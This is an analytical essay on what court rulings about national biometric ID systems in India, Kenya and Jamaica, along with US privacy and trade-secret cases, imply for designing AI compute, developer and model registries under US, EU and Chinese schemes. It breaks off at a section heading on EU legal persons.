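# What national biometric ID litigation suggests for designing AI compute and model registries

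## What AI registries record and why ID systems are a useful comparison

An AI registry is an official record of the hardware, companies or models behind advanced artificial intelligence. Officials want these records because the most capable models are trained in a few very large computing jobs, and a regulator who can find those jobs might be able to act before a dangerous model reaches the public. China and the European Union already run some form of registry, while most American registries are still only proposals in bills before Congress.

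Most of these schemes rely on compute, the amount of computation used to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations. During training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data. For the largest models, this can take more than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators like compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists.

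National biometric ID systems are an older kind of compulsory state record, in which a government collects fingerprints, iris scans or photographs from its population to confirm who people are. India, Kenya and Jamaica all passed laws for such systems, and opponents sued in all three countries. The judges had to consider which law authorised the collection, where the data was stored, who could see it, and what happened to people whose fingerprints would not scan. AI registries have no comparable case law, so the ID rulings are the closest substitute available to registry designers, if the two kinds of record are similar enough. That depends a good deal on the type of AI registry.

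### Five instruments and one training run

People use "registry" loosely to mean a register of chips or data centres, customer checks by cloud providers, developer registration, model registration, and sometimes licensing. The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one job through all five.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has spent $2 billion on AI over three years but owns no data centre, so it rents 50,000 AI chips from a cloud company. If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the cluster performs 5 × 10¹⁹ a second, and the run lasts 6 million seconds, or about seventy days.

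A chip register would be filled in before Larkfield signed anything. The cloud company owns the chips, and it or the manufacturer would tell a trade ministry who owns each one and where it is. A data-centre register is coarser and has one entry for the whole building. Larkfield's name appears in neither. An official would learn that a certain address holds a lot of computing capacity, but not what it computes. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an international chip register of this kind in 2024. Without one, the best count available is the seller's own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on whether he really had counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a customer at the centre of allegations that chips had reached China.

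The customer check happens when Larkfield asks to rent compute. Banks have long had to establish who their customers are, and a know-your-customer (KYC) check puts the same duty on a cloud provider. The provider would record Larkfield's legal name, its owners, how it pays and perhaps how much compute it wants. The state requires this record, but a private company keeps it, and the state sees it only on request or when a customer's order is large enough to trigger a report.

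Under developer registration, Larkfield files with a ministry once it is big enough or starts training models above some size. It has one entry however many models it trains. Model registration creates an entry for each model, with its name, its release date, and perhaps the compute used to train it and its safety test results. A company with one developer entry may have ten model entries, and someone has to decide whether a retrained version of an old model counts as an eleventh.

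Larkfield can proceed once it has filed all of that paperwork. Under licensing, it must wait for an authority's approval before it can lawfully release the model (or, in stricter versions, train it). The regulator's file then holds the application, the test evidence, the decision and any conditions. Of these records, it is by far the most detailed and the most attractive to a thief.

The name a government gives its system doesn't reliably show whether it is registration or licensing. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers developers above a certain size. Such a developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. This is registration, though it reads like a licence, because nothing in the subsection lets officials reject a complete filing. Chinese officials call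 their system filing, but it works more like a licence because in practice they test a service before it may open to the public.

### What exists in December 2026 and what is only proposed

| Scheme | Instrument | Who holds the record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Act (S.5054) | Data-centre register | US Energy Department and Environmental Protection Agency | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer registration | US Commerce Department | Bill, in revision |
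| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | Model registration | US standards agency, NIST | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing | US Commerce Department | Bill, new in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing with a power to block release | US Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
| EU notification duty | Model registration | European Commission | In force since August 2025 |
| EU high-risk database | Registration of AI systems by use | European Commission | In law; Commission proposed a delay |
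| China's generative AI filing | Close to licensing | Cyberspace Administration of China | In force since August 2023 |

The American bills will lapse if they have not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again.

The Data Center Act is the closest of them to a federal compute registry, though it is still not very close. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia unveiled it in July 2026 as part of a larger package. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing on that package, the bill would cover every facility with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it does any AI work. Larkfield's rented cluster would probably draw nearly 100 megawatts. Operators of new sites would submit estimates 180 days before opening, operators of existing sites would report every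 year, and the two agencies would publish the results. The reports would cover water, electricity, backup power and land use, but not chips or tenants. A reader could find the building that houses Larkfield's cluster and guess from its electricity use how much computing it might hold, but could not tell from the reports that Larkfield was a tenant.

The United States briefly had a more direct reporting requirement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models, but it had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025.

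Developer registration is the part of the FRONTIER Act that concerns a registry designer. Under the July text, a large developer would tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who it is and who owns it, and would renew the statement every year. The Under Secretary would publish a list of those who had filed, and a developer without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day. Larkfield, with its $2 billion, would be on the list if its revenue also met the bill's much lower threshold. The bill has no central register of models, so Larkfield's model would not be listed. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model on their own websites, leaving the public record of models scattered across company sites. A developer releasing a model under confidentiality for security reasons could withhold the report from the public and send it to the Under Secretary instead.

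LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November, in a release carried by the Targeted News Service, with the full text to follow. The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a developer could have to file in several places.

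Warner's other bill, the Secure AI Act, would create a true model registry. NIST, the federal standards agency, would maintain it publicly, and providers would have to register a model before putting it on the market. A far more intrusive provision would require providers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The agency could offer guidance but could not block the release. King & Spalding described the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime", and thought Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends. The bill also defines the models it covers by capability, with no fixed threshold of computing operations, so Larkfield could not tell from its compute invoice alone whether it had to register.

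The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before AI models are released, according to a press release distributed by the Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would do the checking, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented as a minimum that states could build on. Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would instead do the checking, working inside AI companies and testing models even before internal use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest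 of the three main bills, but see its timetable as its biggest weakness because most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Proposals to license AI models predate these bills. OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models early in the debate, before opinion moved towards published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The US government has recently been doing something like licensing without a statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four members of Congress from both parties then asked the department for its legal authorities, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). Soon afterwards OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview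 at the government's request, until the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalised government approval of model releases. The arrangement is formally voluntary, since the June 2026 executive order behind it invites but does not oblige companies to hand over models up to 30 days before release.

The European Union's AI Act creates separate records for general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of knowing that it will. Larkfield's run is thirty times that threshold, so it could owe notice before training had finished. The Commission publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. A separate EU database covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening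 job applicants or scoring credit. It would not include Larkfield's model, but it would include a bank's credit-scoring tool built on that model. Most entries are meant to be public, while police and border authorities file in a restricted section. The duty to register was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

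China has the largest operating scheme of this type. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI services capable of swaying public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The administration counted 748 completed filings at the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. It also counted 435 applications that build on a model already on file and go through a lighter local registration. At the 2025 pace, completed filings would have passed 1,100 by December 2026.

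### How a national biometric ID system works

A person enrols once, at a registration office, where an operator scans their fingers, irises or face. Software reduces each image to a template, a compact set of measurements such as the points where a fingerprint's ridges end or split. The system compares the new template with every template on file to catch anyone trying to enrol twice. If it finds no match, the office issues an identity number. India's Aadhaar, the largest such system, takes ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph, and more than 1.3 billion people have its twelve-digit number.

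The duplicate search gets harder as the database grows. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, and there are *N* people on file, each new enrolment will produce about *pN* false matches. With a billion people on file, an error rate of one in a billion still yields roughly one false match per enrolment. Large systems combine fingerprints with iris scans to reduce *p*. When the errors are independent, their probabilities multiply, and *p* falls by many orders of magnitude.

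Aadhaar stores the templates in one central repository. Germany stores the fingerprints for its identity card on the card's chip and keeps no national fingerprint file, so its offices have no central file to search for duplicates.

Authentication happens repeatedly. At a ration shop, for example, a customer gives an identity number and presses a finger to a reader, and the system compares the print with the one template stored under that number and returns a yes or no. False matches hardly matter here because there is only one comparison. The larger problem is false rejection, when a worn fingertip or a bad connection turns away the right person. If one genuine attempt in a hundred fails and a country makes 50 million genuine attempts a day, half a million fail daily. Each attempt can also be logged, and over the years the logs become a record of where people went and what they claimed.

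Registering a model or company is like enrolling a person in an ID system. AI registries have had little that resembles authentication, but that would change if cloud providers had to check each customer against a government list of developers before renting out chips. The registry would then have a log of who sought compute, from whom and when.

### The proportionality test

Judges in the ID cases had to decide how much collection was too much. Most of them used some version of the proportionality test, which German courts developed and courts in Canada, India, Kenya and elsewhere have adopted. Courts usually ask first whether any law permits the measure, then apply the test's four steps. To illustrate the steps, suppose a town council finds that people are lending their discounted bus passes to friends, and orders every pass holder to give a fingerprint, which the council will store.

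1. *Legitimate aim.* The measure must pursue a lawful purpose. Stopping fare fraud is one.
2. *Suitability.* The measure must serve that purpose. Fingerprint readers would catch most borrowed passes, so the council is still in the clear.
3. *Necessity.* No gentler measure may do the job about as well. A photograph on the pass would catch nearly as many borrowers and needs no fingerprint file. The council loses here.
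4. *Balance.* The gain must be worth the cost to rights. Suppose photographs turned out to be useless. A court would still weigh perhaps €20,000 a year in lost fares against the fingerprints of 40,000 passengers, and the council would probably lose again.

Governments seldom lose on the question of purpose, because nearly every compulsory database has a legitimate one. The main dispute is whether the database is necessary and whether its benefits justify the intrusion on rights. Necessity depends on evidence about the alternatives, most of which the government holds, and judges vary in how hard they press for it. The test can also give different results for different uses of the same database. In its 2018 judgment on Aadhaar, the majority of the Indian Supreme Court upheld the use of the database for welfare payments but struck down the compulsory linking of bank accounts to it.

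American courts do not use the proportionality test under that name. They apply levels of scrutiny that are stricter for some rights than for others, so a challenge to the FRONTIER Act's developer list would proceed differently from one in Delhi or Nairobi. The ID rulings have no legal force in the United States, but American drafters can still use them as a list of questions that judges have found worth asking. The rulings are more directly relevant to the European registers because proportionality is part of EU law.

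### Where the comparison holds and where it weakens

Both kinds of record are compulsory. An Indian family that needs subsidised grain cannot easily refuse Aadhaar, and a developer that wants access to the European market must notify the Commission. In both cases, a state body sets the terms and mostly holds the data, which is sensitive enough that people will try to steal it or use it for other purposes.

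AI registries and ID systems differ most obviously in whom they record. ID systems record people, and the judgments relied heavily on those people's privacy and dignity. How far companies can claim similar interests is contested.

Aadhaar covers 1.3 billion people, while the FRONTIER Act's list would probably run to a few dozen companies at most, since a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years to belong on it. At that size the *pN* problem disappears, and an official can check a doubtful entry by telephone. But secrecy is harder to protect. A statistics office can publish averages over a million citizens without exposing any of them, but if it published an average over six AI developers, each could learn a good deal about the other five. The typical form of cheating also changes, from one person holding two numbers to one project spread across several subsidiaries,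 each below the threshold. Unlike a person, who can't get a second set of fingerprints, a company can create another company in an afternoon. The July FRONTIER text deals with this by adding up revenue and spending across affiliates.

Leaks from the two kinds of system also do different harm. A stolen fingerprint template stays useful to a thief for as long as its owner lives, but most registry entries lose their value sooner. Larkfield's planned release date is valuable to a competitor in March and worthless after the launch in April. Model weights are the exception. They are not a registry entry under any of these schemes, but under the Secure AI Act they would go to a government agency alongside the registration. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and whoever has it can run the model. Stolen weights could therefore hurt people who have never heard of the company, while most of the damage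 from a stolen ID file falls on the people in it.

Company records also identify people. Under the July FRONTIER text, a privately held developer would name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. Customer checks would collect more personal information, because some customers are individuals. If a graduate student rented chips on a personal credit card, the cloud provider would have a file with the student's name, identity document and history of computing jobs. That file would be much more like an Aadhaar log than like anything Larkfield would send to the Commerce Department, and the student could raise most of the objections that citizens raised against the ID systems.

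## Which objections carry over from citizens to companies

A common objection to citing the ID rulings against an AI registry is that companies don't face the harms those rulings addressed. The judges in Delhi, Nairobi and Kingston were protecting people who had to give up measurements of their own bodies, and who might go hungry if a scanner failed to recognise them. On this view, a developer like Larkfield can't rely on the Aadhaar judgment because it can't suffer either harm.

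The reply makes much of the case law inapplicable, but less than it seems to, because several of the holdings did not depend on the claimants having bodies, and a registry of companies would also contain information about many people.

### What the judges could have decided without a fingerprint

Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2020 on an amended registration law that let officials collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The judges declared this collection intrusive and unnecessary, and unconstitutional to the extent that no legislation specifically authorised it. DNA collection is intrusive because it reveals a person's illnesses and relatives, so that objection does not carry over to companies. The objection about missing legislation would apply equally to officials collecting chip serial numbers.

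The reasoning in the Indian Supreme Court's 2018 judgment splits in the same way. In much of it, the majority weighs the dignity of a poor family that receives food against the dignity of a person whose identity the state records, which has no equivalent for Larkfield. But the majority also struck down two provisions that had little to do with people's bodies. One let private companies use Aadhaar to check identities based only on a contract, and the other let a senior civil servant order disclosure for national security without a judge's involvement. A developer whose filings went to another ministry on an official's signature could make much the same complaints.

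Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the country's entire ID law in 2019, but its reasoning carries over least well to companies. The judges gave great weight to a person's freedom to choose what to tell the state, and to the criminal penalties for not enrolling. A company can hardly claim a general right to stay out of registers, since it comes into existence when a registrar enters it in one.

Apart from objections about the body, dignity and personal choice, companies can raise the same demands as citizens for lawful authority, a defined purpose, safeguards and some independent check. They still need a right of their own to base these arguments on. In India the privacy right comes mainly from Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. A company would therefore do better with Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law to "any person" and which Indian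 courts also use against arbitrary official action.

The US Supreme Court took a similar approach in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), after the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. Justice Jackson wrote that companies cannot claim privacy on equal terms with individuals, but he required that the inquiry fall within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant. These requirements are weak versions of the lawful-authority and limited-purpose holdings, and agencies rarely fail them. In 2011 the Court held that AT&T had no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act.

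Procedural objections also hold up better than substantive ones against AI licensing. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concluded that substantive due process and equal protection, the American guarantees against arbitrary and unequal laws, pose minimal obstacles to licensing AI models. Procedural due process, however, requires the government to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, and officials cannot then take that interest away without a fair procedure.

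### The people in a company registry

A graduate student who rents chips on a personal credit card is the clearest example of an individual a compute registry could cover. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) lists what the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have required cloud providers to report about foreign customers who train large models: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. For a company like Larkfield, this is roughly what appears on its letterhead and invoices. For an individual, it is a home address, a bank and, through the IP addresses, a rough record of where the person logged in. The student's jobs would be far too small to trigger such a report, but the draft rule's identity check applied to foreign customers of any size, and a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

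Registries include staff details because someone has to sign the form. The EU's AI Act expressly provides for its high-risk database to hold the names and contact details of the people who register a system and have legal authority to represent the company. Larkfield's compliance officer might not mind, but one at a company that attracts protesters might mind a lot, and would have data-protection rights that the employer lacks.

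Registries that ask who is behind a company, as the FRONTIER Act would, list its owners. American small-business owners have fought the Corporate Transparency Act's ownership filings partly on privacy grounds. In 2022, the EU's highest court ended general public access to company-ownership registers.

Small researchers are the easiest to overlook because most registry proposals target much larger developers. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, sets no minimum size. Its definition of a developer includes an individual who substantially modifies a generative system for public use. Someone who retrains a free model at home and puts it online may therefore have to publish the same kind of summary as xAI.

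How much of the ID case law applies to an AI registry depends largely on where the registry's drafters set the threshold. Very little of it applies to a list as short as the FRONTIER Act's, but most of it, apart from the holdings about the body, applies to customer checks on everyone who rents a chip.

### A central database that survived: Whalen v. Roe

The closest American counterpart to the ID rulings is *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), about a prescription database in New York. Legislators worried that dangerous but legal drugs were reaching the black market, so a 1972 law required doctors who prescribed drugs such as methadone and amphetamines to use a triplicate form. One copy, with the patient's name, address and age, went to the health department in Albany, where staff transferred the details to magnetic tape for a computer. About 100,000 forms arrived every month. Patients and doctors sued,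 and some patients said they feared being labeled addicts.

A lower court found for the patients because New York had not shown that it needed their names. The department had used the computer data in only two investigations of patients during the first twenty months. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Stevens wrote that a court may not strike down a law touching on privacy simply because it finds the law unnecessary, and that New York was entitled to experiment. American law differs most sharply from the proportionality test on this point. The town council that lost its bus-pass fingerprint case because photographs would have been enough would probably have won before these justices.

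The justices did examine security closely. The department kept the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years. A locked wire fence and an alarm protected the room, and the computer ran offline, so nobody could read the tapes from a terminal outside it. Seventeen employees and 24 investigators had access to the files. Anyone who publicly disclosed a patient's identity faced up to a year in prison and a $2,000 fine. Stevens acknowledged the threat to privacy in large computerised data banks, but declined to say how the Court would judge a leak or a system without comparable security. Justice Brennan added in a concurrence that central storage and easy access greatly increase the potential for abuse, and that some curb on the technology might prove necessary in the future.

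*Whalen* therefore gives an AI registry considerable freedom over what to collect, if its security is good. It is weak support for anything more, because the Court has never firmly established the constitutional right that the patients invoked. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Court assumed that the right existed and still upheld background checks for contractors. A locked room with no outside connection is also much easier to defend than an online portal used by developers, auditors and several agencies.

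Courts also ask whether a register is necessary when it threatens freedom of association. California used to require charities to file forms naming their major donors with the state attorney general, who promised to keep them confidential. Staff mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online, and investigators rarely used them. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three because the state had demanded sensitive names from tens of thousands of charities without tailoring the demand to its need. A registry that required the names of every contributor to an open-source AI project, or every backer of a controversial laboratory, might invite a similar claim, though nobody has yet brought one.

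### Bank files and hotel registers

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, gives companies little protection against a duty to keep records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to identify their customers, keep copies of cheques and report large cash transactions. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld those rules. It held that keeping a record was not a search, because the government could see the records only through legal process, and that the reports were reasonable because banks were parties to the cash transactions. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes the majority needed, warned that a significant extension of the reporting requirements would raise difficult questions, because a person's transactions can reveal their activities, associations and beliefs.

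A know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would resemble the Bank Secrecy Act, applied to chip rentals instead of cash transactions. The provider is a party to the rental and already knows who is paying, and a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations would keep ordinary customers out of the reports, as the cash threshold did. The Powell and Blackmun warning would start to matter if Congress lowered that threshold until the reports described thousands of individuals.

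A company can have a valid objection to handing over records even when it must keep them. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four, because a hotelier had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker without risking arrest. The duty to keep the records stood, since nobody had challenged it. The inspection requirement was easy to fix, because the police could serve a subpoena that the hotelier could contest before complying.

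*Patel* gives companies a protection similar to the one the Indian majority gave citizens when it called for a judge's involvement in national-security disclosures. An AI statute that let officials read a cloud provider's customer files on the spot, and fined the provider for refusing, would be vulnerable to challenge, but one that used subpoenas probably would not.

Under an exception to the warrant requirement, inspectors need no warrant in "closely regulated" industries if the statute itself limits when and how they inspect. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Los Angeles argued that hotels were a fifth, but the majority answered that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. AI developers would find it awkward to make the same argument, because several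 of them have warned the public for years about the risks of AI. A licensing scheme with detailed operating conditions would strengthen the case for applying the exception to them.

### Lu's line between usage figures and content

Banks and hotels can read their own records. Lu's article deals with the harder case, in which the government wants to know what a customer is computing but the provider may be unable to tell. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data, in many cases with keys the provider never sees. They also sell confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even while the chips process it.

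Lu first considers who does the searching. The Fourth Amendment binds the government, so a search by Amazon counts only if Amazon acts as the government's agent. Online companies must report images of child abuse that they find, and several federal courts have held that a company that chooses to look for them is still a private actor. By that reasoning, providers would remain private actors under a rule like the 2024 draft, which would have made them report training runs they already knew about. A rule that made them inspect customers' data would probably turn them into agents, because they have no business reason to do it and have designed their systems so that they can't. Even after a private search, two appeals courts require police to get a warrant before opening a file that the company's software flagged but no employee looked at, though two others disagree.

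The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encryption to a locked briefcase, which courts protect. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of digital searches, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which isn't protected once someone translates it. Lu agrees with critics who reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas encryption shuts out everyone without the key. Terms of service make the answer less certain, because courts disagree on whether a broad clause counts as consent to a search.

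Usage figures have less protection because the provider needs to know how many chips Larkfield rented, for how long and at what price for its own billing, much as a telephone company needs the numbers a customer dials. Lu concludes that a rule asking only for these figures would probably survive both the Fourth Amendment and the First, which protects against forced speech as well as censorship.

Lu sees two kinds of demand as doubtful under the First Amendment. The first is a demand for subjective risk judgements. The draft rule asked providers to report models that could aid malicious cyber activity, but didn't explain how to decide which models those are. A provider's answer would be an opinion, and courts are much less tolerant of compelled opinions than of compelled facts. The second is a demand for a back door. Lu argues that ordering a provider to write software that defeats its own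 encryption would force it to express a view of privacy that it rejects, and that a back door affecting every customer would be far too broad to justify.

The back-door argument is the weakest part of the article. It depends on treating encryption code as expression, and many courts separate expressive code from code that performs a function. The court that issued the best-known ruling that encryption code is speech later withdrew it. Apple raised the same argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got in by other means before a court had settled it. The argument about risk judgements is stronger, but American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports since 1996, and deciding what is suspicious takes judgement too.

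Where content begins is also open to dispute. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, suggested that monitoring software on the chips should collect only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run had passed a compute threshold, and should not collect training data. By Lu's reasoning, a threshold reading is a usage figure, but a snapshot of the weights is content, and about the most valuable content Larkfield has.

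Lu concedes that staying on the safe side makes a registry less useful, because the regulator receives less information, and usage figures, though lawful and easy to collect, are a poor guide to danger.

### The third-party doctrine, before and after Chatrie

The government can answer these objections with the third-party doctrine, under which a person who voluntarily gives information to someone else loses any Fourth Amendment claim to it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Read broadly, it would cover everything Larkfield has uploaded to a cloud company. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recently gave it a broad reading in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, holding that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, cites the ruling as a sign of how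 aggressively some courts still apply the doctrine.

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily share with a company. Police looking for a bank robber in Virginia had obtained from Google the location records of every phone near the scene, which led them to Okello Chatrie. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that this was a search, even though Google stored the records and Chatrie had turned on location tracking himself. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own wherever a company stores them. She also rejected the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to count, because officials could pick any hours they liked from an all-encompassing database.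 The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant had made the search lawful.

Lu wrote before *Chatrie*, which strengthens the argument about content. The argument about usage figures also survives, because Kagan distinguished location data from bank and telephone records and left the older cases standing. Companies should be careful about claiming much more, because her opinion rests on how revealing a person's movements are and how little choice anyone has about carrying a phone. A company that negotiates a contract for 50,000 chips has plenty of choice, and its electricity bill doesn't reveal personal details such as religion.

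Larkfield has a stronger claim over encrypted data, because the third-party doctrine is hard to apply there even on its own reasoning. The 1976 bank case depended on the depositor having exposed his cheques to the bank's employees in the ordinary course of business. A customer who keeps the only key has not exposed the data to anyone at the cloud company. Justice Gorsuch gave Chatrie a sixth vote on reasoning that may suit companies even better. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), he treated the data as the user's own property. Companies own property as fully as people do, so on that approach they would not need to show that they have a private life.

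The Stored Communications Act fills some of the gap. It limits what cloud providers may disclose and requires the government to use legal process to get records, from a subpoena for some to a warrant for others (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). Congress could change these protections with an ordinary law, including the one that sets up a compute registry.

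### Trade secrets and the promise on the form

Trade secrets are the best claim that companies have and citizens mostly lack. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property, so the government may have to pay if it takes one. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency costly test data to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when considering rival products and to publish some of it.

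Whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto had filed its data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the statute let companies mark data as secret and promised to protect it, so breaking that promise would be a taking. The statute made no such promise before 1972. After the 1978 amendments, companies knew what the agency might do with their data, and those that filed anyway had accepted those terms in exchange for a registration. Even for data filed while the promise was in force, Monsanto could not stop the agency from breaking it and could only seek compensation afterwards.

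A registry designer can largely settle this question by listing in the statute which fields officials will publish or share, because a later takings claim is weak if developers knew the terms from the start. The claim is stronger if a ministry collects information under one promise and then publishes it under another. Takings law concerns what the government itself does with property, so it may not help Larkfield if hackers steal its weights from an agency.

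The law limits what a government can demand from companies as a condition of doing business. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that selling cigarettes in Massachusetts did not entitle the state to publish the makers' ingredient lists. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit that officials can grant in exchange for property. A court will probably have to decide whether releasing an AI model is more like selling raisins or selling pesticide.

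xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried a trade-secret claim against AB 2013 and has so far got nowhere with it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers twelve topics, including the sources of the data, its approximate volume and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) records the resulting case as *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*. xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels its speech and is unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data might in principle be a trade secret, according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, but found that xAI had not shown its data or methods to be more sensitive than its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency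 Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". It can't have helped that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes. CAIDP, a policy group, supports California in the case.

### Compelled speech and the xAI appeal

xAI's speech claim is in better shape. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review that a court may apply when a law makes a company publish something:

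- *Strict scrutiny* is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.
- *Central Hudson* review, named after a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech. The interest must be substantial and the law no more extensive than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, from 1985, applies to required statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only a reasonable relation to the government's interest and must not be unduly burdensome. Most such laws survive.

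Lu's confidence about usage figures depends on *Zauderer* review. Judge Bernal declined to apply *Zauderer* to AB 2013 because the Supreme Court has used it only for misleading advertising, though he was inclined to think the required summaries were factual and uncontroversial. He applied *Central Hudson* instead. He found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November.

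The same appeals court has already ruled against laws that require companies to give opinions. In 2024 it blocked a California requirement that online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because the reports would make businesses "opine on" harmful content. A model registry that required developers to assess how dangerous their models are would risk the same objection. A developer's view of catastrophic risk is a judgement on a disputed scientific question, and the court has also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk. By contrast, a safety test score or a description of a policy the company already follows looks more like a fact. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of contested issues.

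Keeping filings confidential doesn't fully resolve the compelled-speech objection. Most of these cases concern public statements, and a confidential filing doesn't make a company say anything to its customers. But the charities that beat California in 2021 were also filing confidentially, and the Supreme Court still made the state justify its demand. A broad Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would affect more than training data disclosure. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear it could nullify transparency laws already in force.

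### Legal persons in EU law

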